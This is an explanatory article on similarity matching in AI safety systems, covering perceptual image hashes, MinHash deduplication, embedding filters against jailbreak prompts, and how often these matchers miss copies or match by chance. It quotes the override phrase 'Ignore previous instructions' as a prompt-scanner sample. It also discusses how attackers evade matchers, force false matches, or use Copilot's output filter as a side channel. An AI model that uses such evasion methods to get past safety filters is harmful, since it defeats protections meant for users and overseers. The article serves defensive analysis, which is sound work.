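# Fuzzy matching as a security check in AI safety systems

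## What similarity matching is and where AI safety systems use it

In similarity matching, also called fuzzy matching, a program measures the distance between two items and treats them as the same if that distance is below a threshold. The items may be images, prompts, training documents or text that a language model has just written. AI companies use the technique to recognise material that they or others have already identified, such as a photograph of child abuse, even after someone has altered it slightly.

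The simpler method is exact matching, which usually relies on a cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any length into a short string of bits called a digest. The US standards agency NIST, which specifies digests of 160 to 512 bits, calls its functions secure because nobody can feasibly find two different messages with the same digest. Any change to a message will, with very high probability, change the digest. This suits digital signatures, which should reveal even a single altered character, but it makes the functions nearly useless for recognising pictures. Changing one bit of a listed photograph, or saving it again at a slightly lower quality, loses the match even though the two files look the same to a person.

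Saving an image again is a benign transformation, meaning a change that leaves an item the same for the system's purpose. Rewording text is benign for a program that looks for leaked exam questions, but not for one that looks for tampering in contracts. A matcher is invariant under a set of transformations if applying them does not change its decision. Exact matching has almost no invariance. Some commercial products offer both exact and similarity matching. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety service, for example, has blocklists that match text only exactly and a separate feature that searches for text with a similar meaning.

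### The four parts of a similarity matcher

A program can't test whether two things are "similar" until someone specifies which features to compare. *Approximate Matching* (Breitinger, Guttman and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with the strings "ababa" and "cdcdc", which have the same pattern but no characters in common. The document, a set of definitions that NIST published for forensic and security work, treats similarity matching as a generalisation of exact matching. A similarity matcher gives a score between 0 and 1 instead of the yes or no that a cryptographic hash gives, so someone has to decide which scores count as a match.

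Such a matcher therefore needs a representation of each item, a distance between representations, a threshold, and a reference list of stored items to compare against. All four are easy to see in a filter that Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, built against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get answers that a model's developer trained it to refuse. The representation is an embedding, a list of numbers (here 1,024 of them) that a neural network produces so that items of similar meaning lie near each other. The reference list *C* holds the embeddings of 13,811 known jailbreak prompts in English. For a new prompt *x* with embedding *f(x)*, the filter computes

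$$s(x) = \max_{c \in C} f(x) \cdot c$$

which is the cosine similarity between the prompt and its nearest neighbour on the list. All the embeddings have length one, so the score is 1 when two of them coincide, and one can read 1 − *s(x)* as the distance. The filter blocks the prompt if *s(x)* reaches the threshold. For use across languages the researchers set it at 0.66, which amounts to a distance of 0.34 or less. The transformation they wanted to tolerate was translation: the list is in English, and the test prompts also came in Russian, Chinese and Arabic. (Translating a jailbreak is "benign" only in the technical sense that the prompt still asks for the same thing.)

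In a sample result from *Vigil*, an experimental open-source prompt scanner by the developer deadbits, the prompt "Ignore previous instructions" is at a distance of about 0.000003 from its own stored copy and about 0.03 from "Ignore earlier instructions".

Breitinger and colleagues describe the match threshold as an empirical value, chosen so that pairs scoring above it probably share something a person would recognise. A looser threshold lets the matcher catch more altered copies, but also more items that happen to be similar without being copies. The matcher can only find versions of items on its reference list. A newly made abusive image has no stored counterpart, so companies that match hashes often run a trained classifier as well.

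### Four uses

The most established use is the search for known child sexual abuse material. It relies on perceptual hashes, which are short codes built so that similar-looking images get equal or close codes. OpenAI's guide for software developers, *Build with child safety in mind*, explains that the method can identify known material even after someone resizes or compresses the file. Developers need both the hashing technology and a list of hashes, and not every supplier provides both. OpenAI uses hash matching to find known material, reports what it finds to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such reports, and bans the account. Anthropic (2026) sent NCMEC 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, of which 12,614 came from hash matching. Companies also scan training data this way. In 2025, Amazon (2026) compared public web data with known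 material before training its models and removed 1,098,047 items.

Embedding lookups for known harmful prompts are newer. One such filter, by Alanova and colleagues, decides by similarity alone. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a layered design in which the lookup is the first stage. The lookup scores a prompt by the three stored jailbreaks most similar to it and flags close matches immediately. A second tool then compares the remaining prompts with known jailbreak strategies.

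A third use is decontamination, the removal of benchmark test items and their copies from training data. Developers test language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, and a score means little if the questions were in the model's training data. Decontamination usually relies on finding shared n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words, tokens or characters. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI counted a shared 13-gram as contamination for GPT-3 and a shared run of 50 characters for GPT-4. This is a crude measure of distance, because it records only whether a document shares such a run. But it tolerates any amount of different text around the shared passage, which an exact comparison of whole documents would not.

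Finally, some developers check a model's output to stop it reproducing passages of its training text. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot has an optional filter for this. GitHub's *Preview* (2022) describes it as blocking suggestions of 150 or more characters that match public code, "ignoring whitespace". In most programming languages, spacing doesn't affect what a program does, so changing it is a benign transformation of the simplest kind. The reference list is enormous. For a related feature that shows users where matching code comes from, GitHub compares suggestions with an index of all public repositories on its site, and typically finds a match for less than one per cent of suggestions.

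### Errors, and the people who cause them

A false positive is a match between items that are not the same for the system's purpose, and a false negative is a failure to match items that are. Yang and colleagues give an example of a false positive. Two different questions about abstract algebra ended in the same four options ("True, True", "False, False" and so on), and an n-gram check flagged one as a copy of the other. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied false negatives of the same kind of check in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They searched the training corpus of the open model Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates, which are texts equivalent in content to a test item but worded differently, and found that they were widespread.

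These errors seem to be accidental, but whether an error is accidental or deliberate matters a good deal for security. A collision is a match between two different items. It is accidental if nobody arranged it and adversarial if someone arranged it on purpose. In evasion, by contrast, someone changes a listed item so that it no longer matches but stays the same for human purposes.

These definitions depend on what counts as "genuinely different". For a cryptographic hash, nobody should be able to find any two different inputs with the same hash. Perceptual hashes are designed not to meet this requirement, because two copies of a photograph at different qualities are different files but should match. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, therefore require that it be infeasible to find two *perceptually different* images whose hashes are equal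 or close. This makes human judgement part of the security definition, which it is not for cryptographic hashes. Not every false positive is a collision. If someone adds an innocent picture to the reference list by mistake, the matcher will correctly identify copies of it, but those matches will still be false positives.

An attacker's ability to cause an error depends partly on access to the matcher. White-box access means knowing its inner workings, such as the weights of the neural network that computes a hash, while black-box access means seeing only its outputs. Apple's perceptual hash, NeuralHash, is on all the company's devices, where researchers have been able to examine it. Microsoft has never disclosed the exact algorithm of PhotoDNA, the perceptual hash that NCMEC and hundreds of companies use, but outside researchers who have managed to run it can see its inputs and outputs.

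Real cases often fall between these extremes. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, assume an attacker who can only send queries and observe answers, but who knows which filters the system contains and how they work. They defend this assumption partly by arguing that developers tend to choose from a few standard tools. Even someone who fully understands how a hash works might not know which hashes are on the reference list.

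### What a match triggers

The consequences of an error, and who bears them, depend on what the system does after a match. The table shows these for the four uses, with separate rows for scanning uploads and scanning training data. It also includes the semantic cache, which is not strictly a safety use. A semantic cache saves computing costs by answering a new question with the stored answer to a similar earlier one.

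| Use | What a match triggers | Who would gain from a false match | Who would gain from a missed match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image hashes on uploads | Block and report; often a ban | Someone who wants to incriminate another person or swamp the reviewers | Someone who shares known abuse material |
| Image hashes on training data | Delete; at some companies also report | Someone who wants certain harmless pictures out of the training data | Someone who wants a model to learn from abuse material |
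| Embedding lookup for known prompts | Block; a refusal takes the place of the answer | Someone who wants other people's harmless requests to fail | Someone who wants the harmful answer |
| Benchmark contamination check | Delete from the training data | Someone who wants a particular document out of the training data | A developer whose test score rises |
| Filter against reproducing training text | Block the output | Someone who wants to suppress a harmless output | Someone who wants to extract or reuse the training text |
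| Semantic cache | Reuse a stored answer | Someone who wants another user to get the wrong answer | Hardly anyone; the model just runs once more |

In most of these rows the reference list holds unwanted items, so an offender would ordinarily want to evade a match. An adversarial collision serves a different aim, since it usually hurts a bystander, such as the account owner or the user who gets a refusal. But a visible match can also help an attacker by revealing information. Debenedetti and colleagues, with black-box access to Copilot, used its output filter to work out the exact cutoff date of the training data. An offender would also want a false match where the list holds *trusted* items and a match grants access. Breitinger and colleagues advise against similarity matching for that purpose, because a sabotaged copy of a program can closely resemble the genuine one.

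A false positive can be harmless in one use and serious in another, and Amazon's scan of its training data shows both. A spokesperson quoted in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) said that the company deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold". This is sensible for deletion, because Amazon was scanning billions of items and losing a million harmless ones could hardly matter to the model. But Amazon also reported every match to NCMEC. When its staff later reviewed the matches, they found that 99.60 per cent were false positives and confirmed only 4,376, and the company retracted the other 1,093,671 reports. Such false reports waste investigators' time on bogus leads, as The Washington Times (2026) observed.

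At Amazon Photos, by contrast, human reviewers verify the hash matches, according to Amazon. Amazon Photos is a storage service, so a match there points to a particular customer. The training-data team has since adopted a similar step. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* lists human review before reporting among the changes Amazon made in 2026.

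### Relying on a matcher for security

As far as anyone has said, Amazon's false positives came from ordinary web pages and a loose threshold. A matcher used for security must also give the right answer when the inputs come from someone who wants it to fail and can keep trying. A low error rate on ordinary photographs is not evidence that it will, because an attacker's inputs are not a sample of ordinary photographs. For this reason, Breitinger and colleagues ask the designer of a matcher to state its measured accuracy and, separately, whether it has any protection against people who make similar things look dissimilar or unrelated things look similar.

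Some uses in the table need this protection more than others. Much benchmark contamination happens by accident when text is copied from the web, so a check that catches accidental copies is useful even if a determined cheat could get past it. Hash matching needs much stronger protection when a match can lead to a person being reported to the police.

Does tolerating harmless changes necessarily let an adversary craft false matches? A matcher that ignores some differences must discard information, and an adversary could hide a different item in what it discards. But showing that false matches exist is not enough, because they may be infeasible to find. Cryptographic digests, for example, are far shorter than most of the files they stand for, so some different files must share a digest, but the functions are still secure if nobody can feasibly find such a pair. To answer yes, we would have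 to show that tolerance makes false matches feasible to find for every matcher that has it, not only for the ones now in use.

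## How matchers are made to ignore harmless changes

A designer can build tolerance into the representation or the threshold, and most matchers rely on both. If the representation leaves out colour, converting a picture to black and white can't affect the result. If the representation does change a little, a loose enough threshold will still produce a match.

Hypha's *Similarity at scale* reproduces Facebook's scale of methods for comparing images. The scale starts with exact comparison of bits, then moves to "syntactic" methods, which compare visible patterns of light and dark, and then to "semantic" methods, which use machine learning. Methods further along the scale find more altered copies but need more computing power. Methods for comparing text follow a similar progression, from exact strings through n-grams to embeddings.

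### Images

Most perceptual hashes follow the sequence that Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel describe. The program puts each picture into a standard form, usually by resizing it and often by removing the colour. It then measures coarse features, such as average brightness or the direction of edges, and condenses the measurements into a short code that it can compare with others.

Resizing removes many of the harmless differences between copies of an image. If a program shrinks a 12-megapixel photograph to 26 by 26 pixels, only 676 values remain, each an average of about 18,000 original pixels. Averaging mostly cancels out the small errors that compression introduces into individual pixels. Copies at different resolutions also end up the same size.

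PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed with the computer scientist Hany Farid in 2009, probably shrinks pictures to this size. Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, reconstructed a likely design of the undisclosed algorithm from public information. In this design, the program divides the small greyscale picture into 36 overlapping squares. For each square, it adds up the rises and falls in brightness, horizontally and vertically, which gives four sums between 0 and 255. The code therefore has 36 × 4 = 144 numbers of eight bits each, or 1,152 bits. It records differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels, so making the whole picture slightly lighter has little effect.

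The usual measure for comparing two PhotoDNA codes is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their numbers. Steinebach knew of no official threshold for a match. In his test on 2,000 photographs, a threshold of 150 matched 98.7 per cent of the copies he had saved at low quality.

PDQ, which Facebook released as open-source software in 2019, averages small areas of a picture and then applies a discrete cosine transform, a calculation also used in JPEG compression. This expresses the picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones that span the whole image to fine ones that carry texture. PDQ keeps a 16 by 16 grid of the broad patterns and discards the fine detail, which is what compression and resizing mostly alter. Each pattern sets one of the hash's 256 bits to 1 if its strength is above the median and to 0 otherwise. Raising the contrast multiplies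 all the strengths by roughly the same factor, so it hardly changes which ones are above the median.

PDQ codes are compared by Hamming distance, the number of bits at which they differ. Unrelated pictures should differ in about 128 of the 256 bits, and PDQ's designers consider a distance of 30 or less a confident match. Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, tested the hash on 225,887 images from Australian police investigations. When they converted the images to other file formats, 99.96 per cent stayed within 30 bits of the original, and about 95 per cent kept the same code.

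Apple built NeuralHash to check photographs that users were uploading to iCloud, a plan it later withdrew. NeuralHash uses a neural network that learns which features to extract. According to The Eclectic Light Company's *How Apple intends checking images for CSAM* (2021), the network is trained on pairs of pictures, each containing an original and either an altered version that people see as the same or a picture that they see as different. Training continues until the network handles both kinds of pair correctly.

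The network's output is an embedding, which a further step reduces to 96 bits. Each bit records on which side of a plane the embedding lies, and two embeddings that point in nearly the same direction will be on the same side of most planes. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) describes altered versions of a photograph as having the same hash, which is a demanding standard. If the planes were random and independent, two embeddings only one degree apart would agree on all 96 bits with probability (1 − 1/180)⁹⁶, or about 59 per cent. So if the codes must be equal, the network has to provide nearly all the tolerance. (Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel read Apple's technical documents as also allowing for near matches.)

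| | PhotoDNA | PDQ | NeuralHash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1,152 bits | 256 bits | 96 bits |
| Features | Changes in brightness within 36 squares | Strength of broad wave patterns | Learned by a neural network |
| Comparison | Usually Euclidean distance | Hamming distance | Equal codes, in Apple's public summary |
| Suggested threshold | None official; researchers suggest 150 to 175 | 30 | None needed if codes must be equal |

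A hash's tolerance depends on how much a harmless change alters its code and how much difference the threshold allows, so the lengths do not show which hash is the most tolerant.

### Text

Text matchers also begin by converting text to a standard form. In *On the resemblance and containment of documents*, Broder assumes a program that reduces each document to a plain sequence of words or letters, without punctuation, capitals, formatting or anything else "that we chose to ignore". Two documents that differ only in those respects are identical after this step.

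Tolerating changes to the words themselves takes more work. In *Identifying and Filtering Near-Duplicate Documents*, Broder (2000) recalls that in 1995 a colleague at the search engine AltaVista asked him for a fingerprint that near-duplicate web pages would share. He objected that fingerprints exist to tell documents apart, however small the difference. He eventually solved the problem by breaking each document into its set of n-grams and comparing the sets.

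The measure he used, now usually called Jaccard similarity, is the number of n-grams that two documents share divided by the number that occur in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

One of Broder's examples compares "a rose is a rose is a rose" with "a rose is a flower which is a rose". Counting single words, the two share three of five distinct words, a similarity of 0.6. With runs of two words it is 3/6, or 0.5, and with runs of three it is 3/7, or about 0.43. Longer n-grams make the measure stricter because changing one word alters every n-gram that contains it, which can be as many as *n*. Very short n-grams can make the measure too lenient, since two texts that use the same words in a different order, with a different meaning, can still score 1.

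Jaccard similarity also penalises differences in length, so an exam question copied into a long web page scores low because it shares only a tiny fraction of the page's n-grams. Broder therefore defined a second measure, containment, which divides the number of shared n-grams by the number in the shorter text and would give this question a score of 1. A simpler rule is to count any single shared n-gram as a match. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) point out that this rule covers a range of definitions, depending on *n*. If *n* is the length of the text, only a verbatim copy counts, while a smaller *n* also catches partial copies. They found it difficult to choose one value of *n* that works in all cases.

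Comparing sets of n-grams is too slow for large collections. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which describes a collection of Somali web text, starts its search for near-duplicates with 1,077,804 documents, or about 580 billion pairs. MinHash, the method Broder devised, makes each comparison faster. A hash function assigns every n-gram a random-looking number, and the program keeps only the lowest number for each document. Every n-gram in the two documents is equally likely to have the lowest number overall. The documents' minimums match exactly when the n-gram with the lowest number occurs in both, so the probability of a match equals the Jaccard similarity.

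A program repeats this with *k* hash functions and estimates the similarity *J* as the share of agreements. The standard error is √(*J*(1 − *J*)/*k*), which is about 0.06 for 64 functions and a true similarity of 0.5.

This still leaves billions of pairs. To avoid comparing them all, programs split each document's list of minimums into *b* bands of *r* numbers, and examine a pair further only if the two documents agree on every number in at least one band. *SEDD* (2025) calls this combination the de facto standard for removing duplicates from language-model training data. *Towards EnergyGPT* (2025) gives the derivation for two documents with similarity *s*. They agree on all *r* numbers in a band with probability *sʳ*, so they fail to agree in that band with probability 1 − *sʳ*. They fail in every band with probability (1 − *sʳ*)*ᵇ*. The probability of at least one agreement is therefore

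$$P(s) = 1-(1-s^r)^b$$

Suppose that *r* = 5 and *b* = 20, which requires 100 hash functions. A pair with similarity 0.8 has a chance of 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, of agreeing in any one band. The chance that it agrees in none of the 20 bands is about 0.67²⁰, or less than 0.0004, so the method catches the pair about 99.96 per cent of the time. A pair with similarity 0.3 has a chance of only 0.0024 of agreeing in any one band.

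| Jaccard similarity | Chance that the method selects the pair |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.7% |
| 0.4 | 18.6% |
| 0.5 | 47.0% |
| 0.6 | 80.2% |
| 0.7 | 97.5% |
| 0.8 | 99.96% |

The chance of a match rises steeply when similarity is around (1/*b*)^(1/*r*), here about 0.55, so banding works as an approximate threshold. The percentages are probabilities over the random choice of hash functions. Once a program has fixed its functions, it always gives the same answer for the same two documents.

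Designers can move the threshold by changing the bands. The pipeline in *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) has 14 bands of eight numbers. By the formula, it selects fewer than one in a thousand pairs with similarity 0.3, but misses nearly 8 per cent of pairs with similarity 0.8. Many programs add a second check, which removes unwanted pairs but can't recover pairs that the bands missed. *SomaliWeb v1*, for example, calculates the exact Jaccard similarity of each selected pair and keeps only those that score at least 0.8.

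N-grams do not reveal that "doctor" and "physician" mean the same, and so designers who want a matcher to ignore rewording usually turn to embeddings. The common measure is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(x,y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert y \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, pictured as arrows from a common point. It is 0 when the arrows are at right angles. The threshold of 0.66 in the jailbreak filter by Alanova and colleagues corresponds to an angle of about 49 degrees.

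The tolerance of an embedding is harder to specify than that of an n-gram check. The effect of changing one word on the Jaccard similarity of two texts can be calculated directly from the texts, but its effect on an embedding depends on what the network learned from its training examples and can be found only by running the network.

### Harmless to whom?

The changes a designer wants a matcher to ignore are easily confused with those it actually ignores, or with those a person would call harmless. A matcher produces false negatives when it reacts to harmless changes and false positives when it ignores changes that matter.

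Apple wanted NeuralHash to give a picture the same hash after someone slightly crops or resizes it or removes its colour. Forsyth (2021), in *Apple’s CSAM detection technology*, an assessment that Apple published, agrees that simple operations like these will not change the hash. But Forsyth also calls the rate of missed matches "moderate", so some copies evidently get a different hash.

Matchers appear to miss far more images when human judgement determines which ones should match. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel identified at least 4,629 images in a collection of celebrity portraits that should have matched another image in the collection. NeuralHash missed about two thirds of these matches when a match required identical codes. PhotoDNA missed about 24 per cent with a threshold of 150, whereas in Steinebach's test it missed little more than one per cent of recompressed copies at the same threshold.

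Much of this difference probably comes from what the researchers counted as the same picture. Steinebach compared photographs with altered copies of themselves. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also counted pictures of a person in a "very close pose", which may be separate photographs. If PhotoDNA fails to match two such photographs, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel would count that as an error, but someone who only wants to find copies would not.

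Designers and users can also disagree about which changes a matcher should ignore. Dalins and colleagues found that PDQ handled minor changes well but did poorly with some larger alterations, which it was not designed for. They suggest treating those alterations as adversarial, because people would make them to avoid detection. This is a reasonable limit on what a hash has to do, but it defines harmlessness by motive. A matcher cannot detect motive, and an innocent user might make the same alteration.

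The threshold affects both how much change a matcher ignores and what kind. *Zyda* (2024), which describes a large training dataset for language models, reports that most duplicates found at a threshold of 80 per cent looked very similar. At 40 per cent, the researchers began to find the same content in different formats.

Steinebach compared a random sample of photographs with a collection of 160,000 to find the closest pairs. The closest was a colour photograph and its black-and-white version, at a distance of 50. The next, at 221, was two photographs that seemed to come from one series. A threshold of 225 would match those two photographs, but a threshold of 175 would not. An investigator looking for everything from one series of abuse images would want the match, and Steinebach notes that some forensic tools use PhotoDNA to find related pictures. A company that reports users for having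 a *known* image has more reason to avoid the match, since people may have reviewed only one of the photographs.

Whether a change to an image is harmless depends on why the original is on the list. When Dalins and colleagues added a word in large letters to their test images, most of the PDQ codes changed by fewer than 10 bits, well within the threshold of 30. This tolerance is clearly right for a list of abuse images, because a caption does not make such an image acceptable. But Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) explains that the company also hashes terrorist propaganda and shares the hashes with other firms. If someone adds a mocking caption to a propaganda picture, PDQ will probably still match it, although the caption reverses the message.

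If a teacher replaces all three numbers in the exam question "A shop sells 12 pens for 8 dollars. How much do 30 pens cost?", the old and new versions share only three of the 21 different three-word runs that occur in either. Their Jaccard similarity is 0.14, and the banding method with *r* = 5 and *b* = 20 would select such a pair about once in 800 cases. The same three replacements in a 500-word document would leave a similarity of about 0.96, if they were far apart and no phrases recurred. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) gives real examples of longer texts with small scattered differences, which a search for exact duplicates would easily miss.

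An embedding would probably put the two versions of the pen question close together, since they have the same subject and wording. Whether they should match is less clear. They have different answers, so they are not equivalent, and a semantic cache that treated them as the same would give a wrong answer. But a model trained on one version would have an advantage on the other, and someone checking a benchmark for leaks might well want to know about it.

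### Similarity is not transitive

If A is identical to B and B is identical to C, then A is identical to C. Mathematicians call this property transitivity, and similarity with a threshold lacks it. Debenedetti and colleagues give a construction that shows this for cosine similarity. With a similarity of 0.9, it produces these three embeddings, all of length one:

$$h=(1,0,0),\quad u=(0.9,\sqrt{0.19},0),\quad v=(0.9,0,\sqrt{0.19})$$

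Both *u* and *v* have a similarity of 0.9 to *h*. But they differ from *h* in unrelated directions, so their similarity to each other is only 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. With a threshold of 0.85, both would match *h* but not each other. If they differed from *h* in opposite directions, their similarity would fall to 0.62.

Small differences can also add up in texts and image hashes. Two pictures whose PDQ hashes each differ from a third picture's by 30 bits can differ from each other by up to 60. Broder observes that consecutive versions of a paper may be roughly the same, while version 100 is probably quite far from version 1. Princeton lecture slides give the example of 100 documents at positions 1, 1.01, 1.02 and so on up to 1.99. With a threshold of 0.01, every document matches its neighbours, but the first and last are 99 times the threshold apart.

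A matcher that compares new items only with a fixed reference list avoids such chains, because every match is within the threshold of a listed item. Chains can form again if the operator adds each matched item to the list. They also form in programs that remove duplicates from training data. *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, for example, links every pair of documents with an estimated similarity of at least 0.8, groups all documents that are linked directly or indirectly, and keeps one document from each group. Some deleted documents may therefore have a similarity well below 0.8 to the one that was kept.

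A designer can restore transitivity by requiring equal codes for a match, as Apple's summary describes for NeuralHash. Every possible picture then belongs to exactly one group, and all the pictures in a group match each other. But any picture can be turned into any other through a long series of tiny changes, so if no tiny change ever altered the code, all pictures would have the same code. The groups must therefore have borders where a barely visible change is enough to lose a match. Even rounding can change the code. The blog Educated Guesswork quotes a developer's warning that NeuralHash codes can differ by a few bits between Apple devices, because small differences in arithmetic accumulate over the network's 200 or more layers.

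MinHash banding reduces this problem by grouping the documents in 20 different ways. Two similar texts that land in different groups in one band have 19 other chances to match. However, matching is then no longer transitive, since A can match B in one band and B can match C in another even if A and C match in none.

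## Collisions that happen by chance

Accidental collisions matter for security because someone who can only try pictures at random will still succeed at the rate these collisions occur. A matcher that often confuses different items by chance can't be secure, however well its operator guards its secrets.

A matching system with a very low error rate can still produce many false matches because it makes so many comparisons. A service that checks a million images against a list of a million hashes makes a trillion comparisons. If one comparison in a billion gives a false match, the service should expect about a thousand false matches. That number grows in proportion to both the number of uploads and the length of the list.

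True matches are also rare. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items in 2024 and identified just over 26,000 as abuse material, or about one in 370,000. If a matcher found all of these but also flagged one harmless item in 370,000, half of its matches would be false.

### The birthday estimate

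Collisions appear even sooner when a program compares every image in a collection with every other. A collection of *N* images contains *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, or roughly *N*²/2. This is why two people in a group of only 23, who form 253 pairs, are more likely than not to share a birthday. An ideal hash of *n* random bits gives two different images the same code with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the expected number of colliding pairs is about

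$$\frac{N^2}{2^{\,n+1}}$$

If *n*-bit hashes are uniformly random, the expected number of colliding pairs among *N* images reaches one when *N* is slightly larger than 2^(*n*/2). For a 96-bit hash such as NeuralHash, 2^(*n*/2) is 2⁴⁸, or about 281 trillion images.

Real hashes do worse than this. The effective hash length *n*′ is the number of bits an ideal random hash would need to show the collision rate actually observed. Suppose that *q* of the *N* images share a code with at least one different image. If collisions are rare, each image has a chance of about *N*/2^*n*′ of being among them, so *q* is about *N*²/2^*n*′ and

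$$n' \approx \log_2\!\left(\frac{N^2}{q}\right)$$

Each lost bit doubles the number of false matches. Losing ten bits multiplies it by about a thousand.

### Portraits that share a hash

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel measured effective length for NeuralHash and PhotoDNA on the same 202,599 celebrity portraits they used to count missed matches, and on an equally large set of pictures without people. They chose faces because both abuse images and the photographs on people's phones often contain them. They also tested blurred copies of the portraits, since abusers may blur faces to hide who they are.

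Ideally, each of NeuralHash's 96 bits should be 1 for half of all images and reveal nothing about the other bits. In a sample of 30,000 pictures without people, every bit was 1 for between 35 and 65 per cent of the pictures. In a sample of 30,000 portraits, 30 bits fell outside that range, and in heavily blurred portraits, 61 did.

A biased bit is less useful for telling images apart. If a bit is 1 with probability *p*, two images agree on it with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². This is 0.5 for a fair bit but 0.68 for a bit that is 1 in 80 per cent of images. If the bits are independent, the probability that two images agree on all of them is the product

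$$P = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(p_i^2+(1-p_i)^2\right)$$

The researchers used the biases they measured to calculate that the first collision between portraits should come after about 12 trillion hashes instead of 281 trillion. That corresponds to an effective length of about 87 bits, which would still be ample.

But the bits were also correlated, and when one bit largely predicts another, the second adds little information. Two fair, independent bits have the same value in about half of all images. Among pictures without people, only 0.22 per cent of bit pairs agreed less than 40 or more than 60 per cent of the time. The figure was 14 per cent for portraits and 48 per cent for heavily blurred ones.

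The first NeuralHash collision between different faces came after roughly 70,000 hashes, or about 2¹⁶. The whole collection contained 12 collisions, involving 24 images. By the formula above, the effective length is log₂(202,599²/24), or about 30.7 bits. Bias accounts for only about nine of the 65 missing bits, so most of the loss must come from dependence between bits. Such dependence is plausible in a collection of mostly frontal portraits, where eyes, mouths and hair are in much the same places. Blurring removes some of the remaining differences, and among the heavily blurred portraits, 588 images shared a code with a different face and the effective length fell to 26 bits.

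PhotoDNA needs a threshold, and the researchers tried the two that earlier work had suggested. At 150 they found one false match, a pair of faces at a distance of 144. At 175 they found 32 false matches. These results imply effective lengths of about 34 and 29 bits, although a PhotoDNA code has 1,152 bits. A threshold reduces the effective length of even an ideal hash, because it lets many codes match each other, but this explains only part of the loss. If PhotoDNA's 144 numbers were random and independent, a threshold of 150 would still leave more than 300 effective bits. Steinebach found that the numbers are far from random. They averaged about 64 over 160,000 photographs, rather than the 127.5 expected of evenly spread values, and they tended to be higher for squares in the middle of the picture than for those at the edges.

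Steinebach saw no false matches at thresholds up to 200, while Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found about one per 600 million pairs at a threshold of 175. The two results are compatible, although Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel present theirs as contradicting his. His larger test compared 600 photographs with 160,000, or 96 million pairs, while theirs covered about 20 billion. At the rate they found, his test had only about a 15 per cent chance of producing any false matches. Steinebach also warned that a service checking billions of images might need a lower threshold than his experiments suggested.

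The pictures without people produced no false matches with either hash. This is good evidence that NeuralHash handles them better than it handles portraits. However, twenty billion pairs without a collision show only that its effective length for these pictures is probably above 32 bits, not that it is close to 96. For PhotoDNA at a threshold of 150, the difference between one collision and none could easily be luck.

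### A million images against a million hashes

If a service compares *M* images with a list of *L* hashes, the expected number of false matches is *ML*/2^*n*′. The table gives this number for a million images and a million listed hashes, none of which come from the same picture.

| Hash and images | Effective length | Comparisons per false match | Expected false matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal 96-bit hash | 96 bits | 8 × 10²⁸ | Practically none |
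| NeuralHash, portraits | 30.7 bits | 1.7 billion | About 570 |
| NeuralHash, heavily blurred portraits | 26.0 bits | 67 million | About 15,000 |
| PhotoDNA at 150, portraits | 34.2 bits | 20 billion | About 50 |
| PhotoDNA at 175, portraits | 29.2 bits | 620 million | About 1,600 |

PhotoDNA at the looser threshold has chance collisions more often than NeuralHash, although its hash is 12 times as long. The figure for the stricter threshold is very uncertain because it is based on a single collision.

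Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel instead project what share of the images in a collection would match at least one different image, because their codes are the same or close enough. In a collection of 100 million portraits, the share would be about 5.5 per cent for NeuralHash, and 0.5 or 16 per cent for PhotoDNA, depending on the threshold. These percentages grow with the size of the collection.

All these estimates assume that the uploads and the listed images resemble the portraits in the study. In practice, the list contains abuse images and most uploads are not close-up faces, so the real numbers could be much lower. The researchers asked organisations with access to abuse images to help with a more realistic test, but had received no positive response when they submitted their paper. Their portraits are also a narrow sample of faces, mostly frontal pictures of celebrities, more than 70 per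 cent of them white. Microsoft's undisclosed settings may also give different results.

The researchers counted fewer false matches because they treated very close poses as the same image and resolved unclear cases in the hash's favor. They also counted only identical codes as matches. If Apple's system would have accepted near matches too, this rule made NeuralHash's rate of missed matches look too high and its rate of false matches look too low.

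Apple told the researchers that it had reproduced all their results and was looking for solutions. The researchers also tested a newer version of NeuralHash, which Apple began installing on Macs around the end of 2023. It again produced 12 collisions among unblurred portraits, and it produced more than the old version among blurred ones. The researchers say their PhotoDNA results hold for the version in current use, and that they are discussing the problems with Microsoft.

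### One in 50 billion

The error rate most often quoted for PhotoDNA, one in 50 billion, first appears as a target. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel quote requirements that Microsoft, NCMEC and Hany Farid drew up in 2008. Two of these were that a system should wrongly classify an image as abuse material no more than once in 50 billion times and that it should correctly classify at least 99 per cent.

Early estimates of PhotoDNA's actual performance were more modest. In 2011, Farid put the false positive rate at between one in two billion and one in ten billion, according to iTnews' *Facebook deploys PhotoDNA to scan for child abuse material*. A case study by ICMEC, an international child protection organisation, gives one in ten billion.

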